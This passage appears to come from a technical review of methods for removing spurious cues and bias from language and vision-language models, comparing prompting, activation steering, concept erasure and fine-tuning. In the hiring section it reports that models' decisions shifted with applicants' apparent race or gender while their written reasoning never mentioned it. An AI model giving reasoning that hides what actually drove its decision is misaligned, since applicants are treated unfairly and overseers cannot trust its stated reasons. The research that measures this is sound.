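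A fixed steering vector is also limited because it shifts every activation by the same amount. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats a layer as computing $Wh+b$ from its input $h$. Steering changes only the constant $b$, while LoRA changes the weight matrix $W$. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues that a uniform shift ignores differences between inputs and can distort useful directions. The effect of a prompt, by contrast, varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that steering improved when its strength varied in this way too, but prompting remained better for complex instructions.

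### Why a single embedding is easier to correct

A CLIP user corrects one vector per picture after the encoder has finished, and CLIP then only compares that vector with the prompts. A language model with 40 layers produces 40,000 vectors when it reads a 1,000-token résumé. If a user erases gender from one of them, later layers can still recover it from the others, such as those for the applicant's name.

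Labels are also a problem because LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, needs vectors labelled with the attribute. It makes the average vectors of the two groups identical, which guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the attribute. A résumé may have one label for the whole text, but nobody has marked which of its tokens carry information about gender. Karvonen and Marks note that such token-level labels often don't exist, and that researchers designed these methods mainly for models that summarise a text in one vector. The guarantee is also weaker inside a language model, because the later layers are nonlinear and could use information that a linear classifier misses.

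### Instructions and erasure in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested both kinds of correction on hiring decisions. They gave models résumés that differed only in names suggesting the applicant's race or gender, and measured the difference in how often the models recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

With short, simple prompts, the warnings worked, and the four open models tested showed differences of about 2 points or less. Adding realistic details about an employer, such as its name, location and culture, raised the gap in favour of Black applicants from 2 to 11 points with Mistral Small 24B. The gap reached 6 to 9 points with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking those three models to reason before answering removed it. A gap appeared again when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, although that test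 used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent group.

For the open models, Karvonen and Marks then applied affine editing to every token at every layer. They found the directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial texts. Such texts are easy to label because swapping the names in a template creates a labelled pair. The correction reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would remain if someone removed only explicit mentions of race.

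After the correction, Mistral Small scored 0.1 points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Gemma-3 12B scored 3.7 points lower. The experiment had no correct answers for who deserved an interview, so equal treatment of matched résumés is a good test of whether names affect the decisions, but it doesn't measure their accuracy.

Smaller models responded much less predictably to warnings against discrimination. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on invented university and job applications. They scored, from 0 to 50, how much decisions varied with the race suggested by the applicant's name. A simple instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's score for admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Another instruction lowered it to 0, but only because Gemma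 then rejected everyone. With Llama, the simple instruction lowered the score from 14.2 to 0.9 but raised the acceptance rate by 47 points. The bias score doesn't capture such changes in acceptance rates, so using it alone could make these results look like successes.

Nguyen and Tan also trained a search to find the part of the activations that carries race, then replaced that part with its average over applicants. This reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%. The correction developed for admissions also worked on hiring, but it could fail when they reworded the prompt or stated the applicant's race outright. Karvonen and Marks had better results across different prompts, perhaps because they used larger models and edited every layer and token rather than a single place.

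*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence against relying on an instruction to correct a model. It tested two prompts meant to reduce bias in hiring, and neither consistently did better than the ordinary prompt.

### Finding directions without labels

RoboShot's inventors later extended its approach to models that write text. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, proposed AlignEZ, which uses the model's own writing in place of human labels:

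1. For each question, ask the model to describe a helpful and a harmful assistant.
2. Have it answer the question once as each, and discard pairs of answers whose embeddings are too similar.
3. Subtract the activations of each harmful answer from those of the helpful one, and find the main directions $\theta$ along which these differences vary.
4. While the model answers new questions, adjust its activations along those directions in five layers.

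To suppress harmful content, step 4 subtracts a component only where it is positive:

$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\langle h,\theta\rangle)\,\theta$$

AlignEZ improved models' answers more consistently than contrastive activation addition, a steering method that used 300 human-labelled examples, but not by more on average. GPT-4 compared the corrected models' answers with the uncorrected models' answers on four kinds of task. The score was the share of answers it judged better minus the share it judged worse. AlignEZ scored above zero in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, and contrastive activation addition did so in only 9. Contrastive activation addition had both larger gains and larger losses, and its average score was 7.4 points, compared with 7.2 for AlignEZ. The test measured the general quality of answers, not whether the models had stopped relying on a spurious cue.

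### Steering against fine-tuning

With enough labels, one can train the steering itself. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, add a small trained correction after every block of the network:

$$h\leftarrow h+W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ compress the activation to a few numbers and then expand it, and $\phi$ can be a simple nonlinear function or left out. On six reasoning benchmarks and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, although the method trained only about 0.04% as many parameters. Like a linear probe, it needs a labelled training set. The results come from ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show whether the method handles distribution shift better.

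In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested a shift. Their models had to decide whether the conclusion of a short argument follows from its premises. The spurious attribute is whether the conclusion sounds true. "All things that have fins live in the desert; dolphins have fins; therefore, dolphins live in the desert" is valid, but models often reject it. Validity and plausibility define four groups, as bird type and background do in Waterbirds.

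For each layer they steer, Maraia and colleagues train a small network on pairs of arguments, one in ordinary words and one with the nouns replaced by letters ("All A are B"). The network learns to predict the activation for the abstract version from the activation for the ordinary one. The model then reads each new argument twice, first to obtain this prediction $\hat a$ and then with its activations $a_t$ moved part of the way towards it:

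$$a_t'=(1-\alpha_t)\,a_t+\alpha_t\,\hat a$$

The share $\alpha_t$ grows over the course of the argument. Training used English arguments with validity labels, and the test also covered nine other languages.

The score is overall accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where validity and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that is right on every argument where they agree and on 80% of those where they conflict scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A model that guesses at random scores 50%. The table averages the published scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the models with results for every method in every language group.

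| Method | English | Six widely used languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.3% | 38.9% | 49.9% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| Steering | 96.5% | 83.5% | 63.8% |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 95.2% | 85.4% | 66.9% |

Prompting did far worse than steering and fine-tuning, the two trained methods, and was close to guessing in the last column. Outside English, fine-tuning beat steering by about 2 and 3 points. Steering comes out ahead in the paper's own averages because they also include its results on three other models, two of them much stronger, for which there are no fine-tuning results outside English. The comparison is still slightly uneven because the steering results average three splits of the data and the other results use one. Although steering avoids fine-tuning, it also lost much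 of its advantage under the shift to the three languages for which models have the least training data, as fine-tuning did.

### Models that look at pictures and answer in words

Models that answer questions about pictures make mistakes much like CLIP's. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from such mistakes. The researchers collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and then human annotators to find 194 where a spurious cue seemed responsible. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to say it is raining although the sun is visible.

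For each question, they then generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the 124 questions where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

All 15 models tested scored lower on the original questions than the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best reached 37.9%, although the same models scored 64–85% on ordinary questions. These results exaggerate the problem, especially for GPT-4o, because the questions were selected using GPT-4o's errors.

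Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that tells the model to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them:

| Model and prompt | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, with warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, plain | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
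| Llama-3.2-11B, with warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

They conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution, which is fair because the corrected models still miss about half of the original questions. But the warning raised every model's score by more than 13 points on both kinds of difficult question, required no labels, and lowered scores on ordinary questions by at most 2 points. GPT-4o's gain on the original questions may be partly an artefact, because those questions were chosen for its errors and almost any change of prompt would fix some of them. Llama and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were not used to select the questions, and their scores also rose.

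Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the difficult questions more, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions more. Yang and colleagues trained the two open models on some of the cues and tested them on others. After training on generated pictures, Qwen's accuracy on the original difficult questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Llama's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on the difficult questions and fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on the ordinary ones. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data roughly halved the losses, but accuracy on the difficult questions then reached only 64.8% for Qwen and 71.2% for Llama.

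Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions. The losses fit another explanation, that the models learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in nearly all of the training examples but usually right on ordinary questions. Newer models have since replaced all 15 tested, so the size of the problem today is uncertain.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested more recent models. Its method, PURGE, trains a model to forget specific associations. In the most successful version, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with an object, and a detector looks for them in photographs. Pictures of the object without its usual companion form the retain set, and pictures of the companion without the object form the forget set. The model answers whether the object is present,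 and training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\ln P(\text{yes})+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\ln\!\Big(1+\Big(\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P_0(\text{yes})}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

where $P_0$ is the original model's probability, $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting and $\beta$ its sharpness. The first term rewards finding the object, and the second penalises seeing it where only the companion is present. Training used about 16,000 examples. It changed LoRA weights and, in two of the models, the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model.

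| Model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32.0% | 60.1% | 54.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.3% | 62.8% | 62.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.5% | 59.2% | 59.8% | 77.2% |

In the training data, the companion appears only when the object is missing, so a model could learn to treat it as evidence against the object. The test includes all four combinations of object and companion, so a model that relied entirely on this cue would have had very low worst-group accuracy. Partial reliance on it could still explain some of the remaining errors.

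The side effects seem smaller than in the SpuriVerse experiment. On a separate benchmark of 2,400 questions about spurious cues, the correction fixed 464 of LLaVA's earlier errors and introduced 18 new ones. The exact counts are doubtful because the paper gives the corrected model's accuracy on that benchmark as 78.3% in one place and 71.9% in another. The paper's baselines also don't include a warning in the prompt, so we don't know how much more training helps than a warning would.

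The paper also applied PURGE to CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, training the whole image encoder. PURGE reached 79.6% worst-group accuracy, while Project-Probe-Aggregate reached 84.3% by training a small layer on frozen embeddings.
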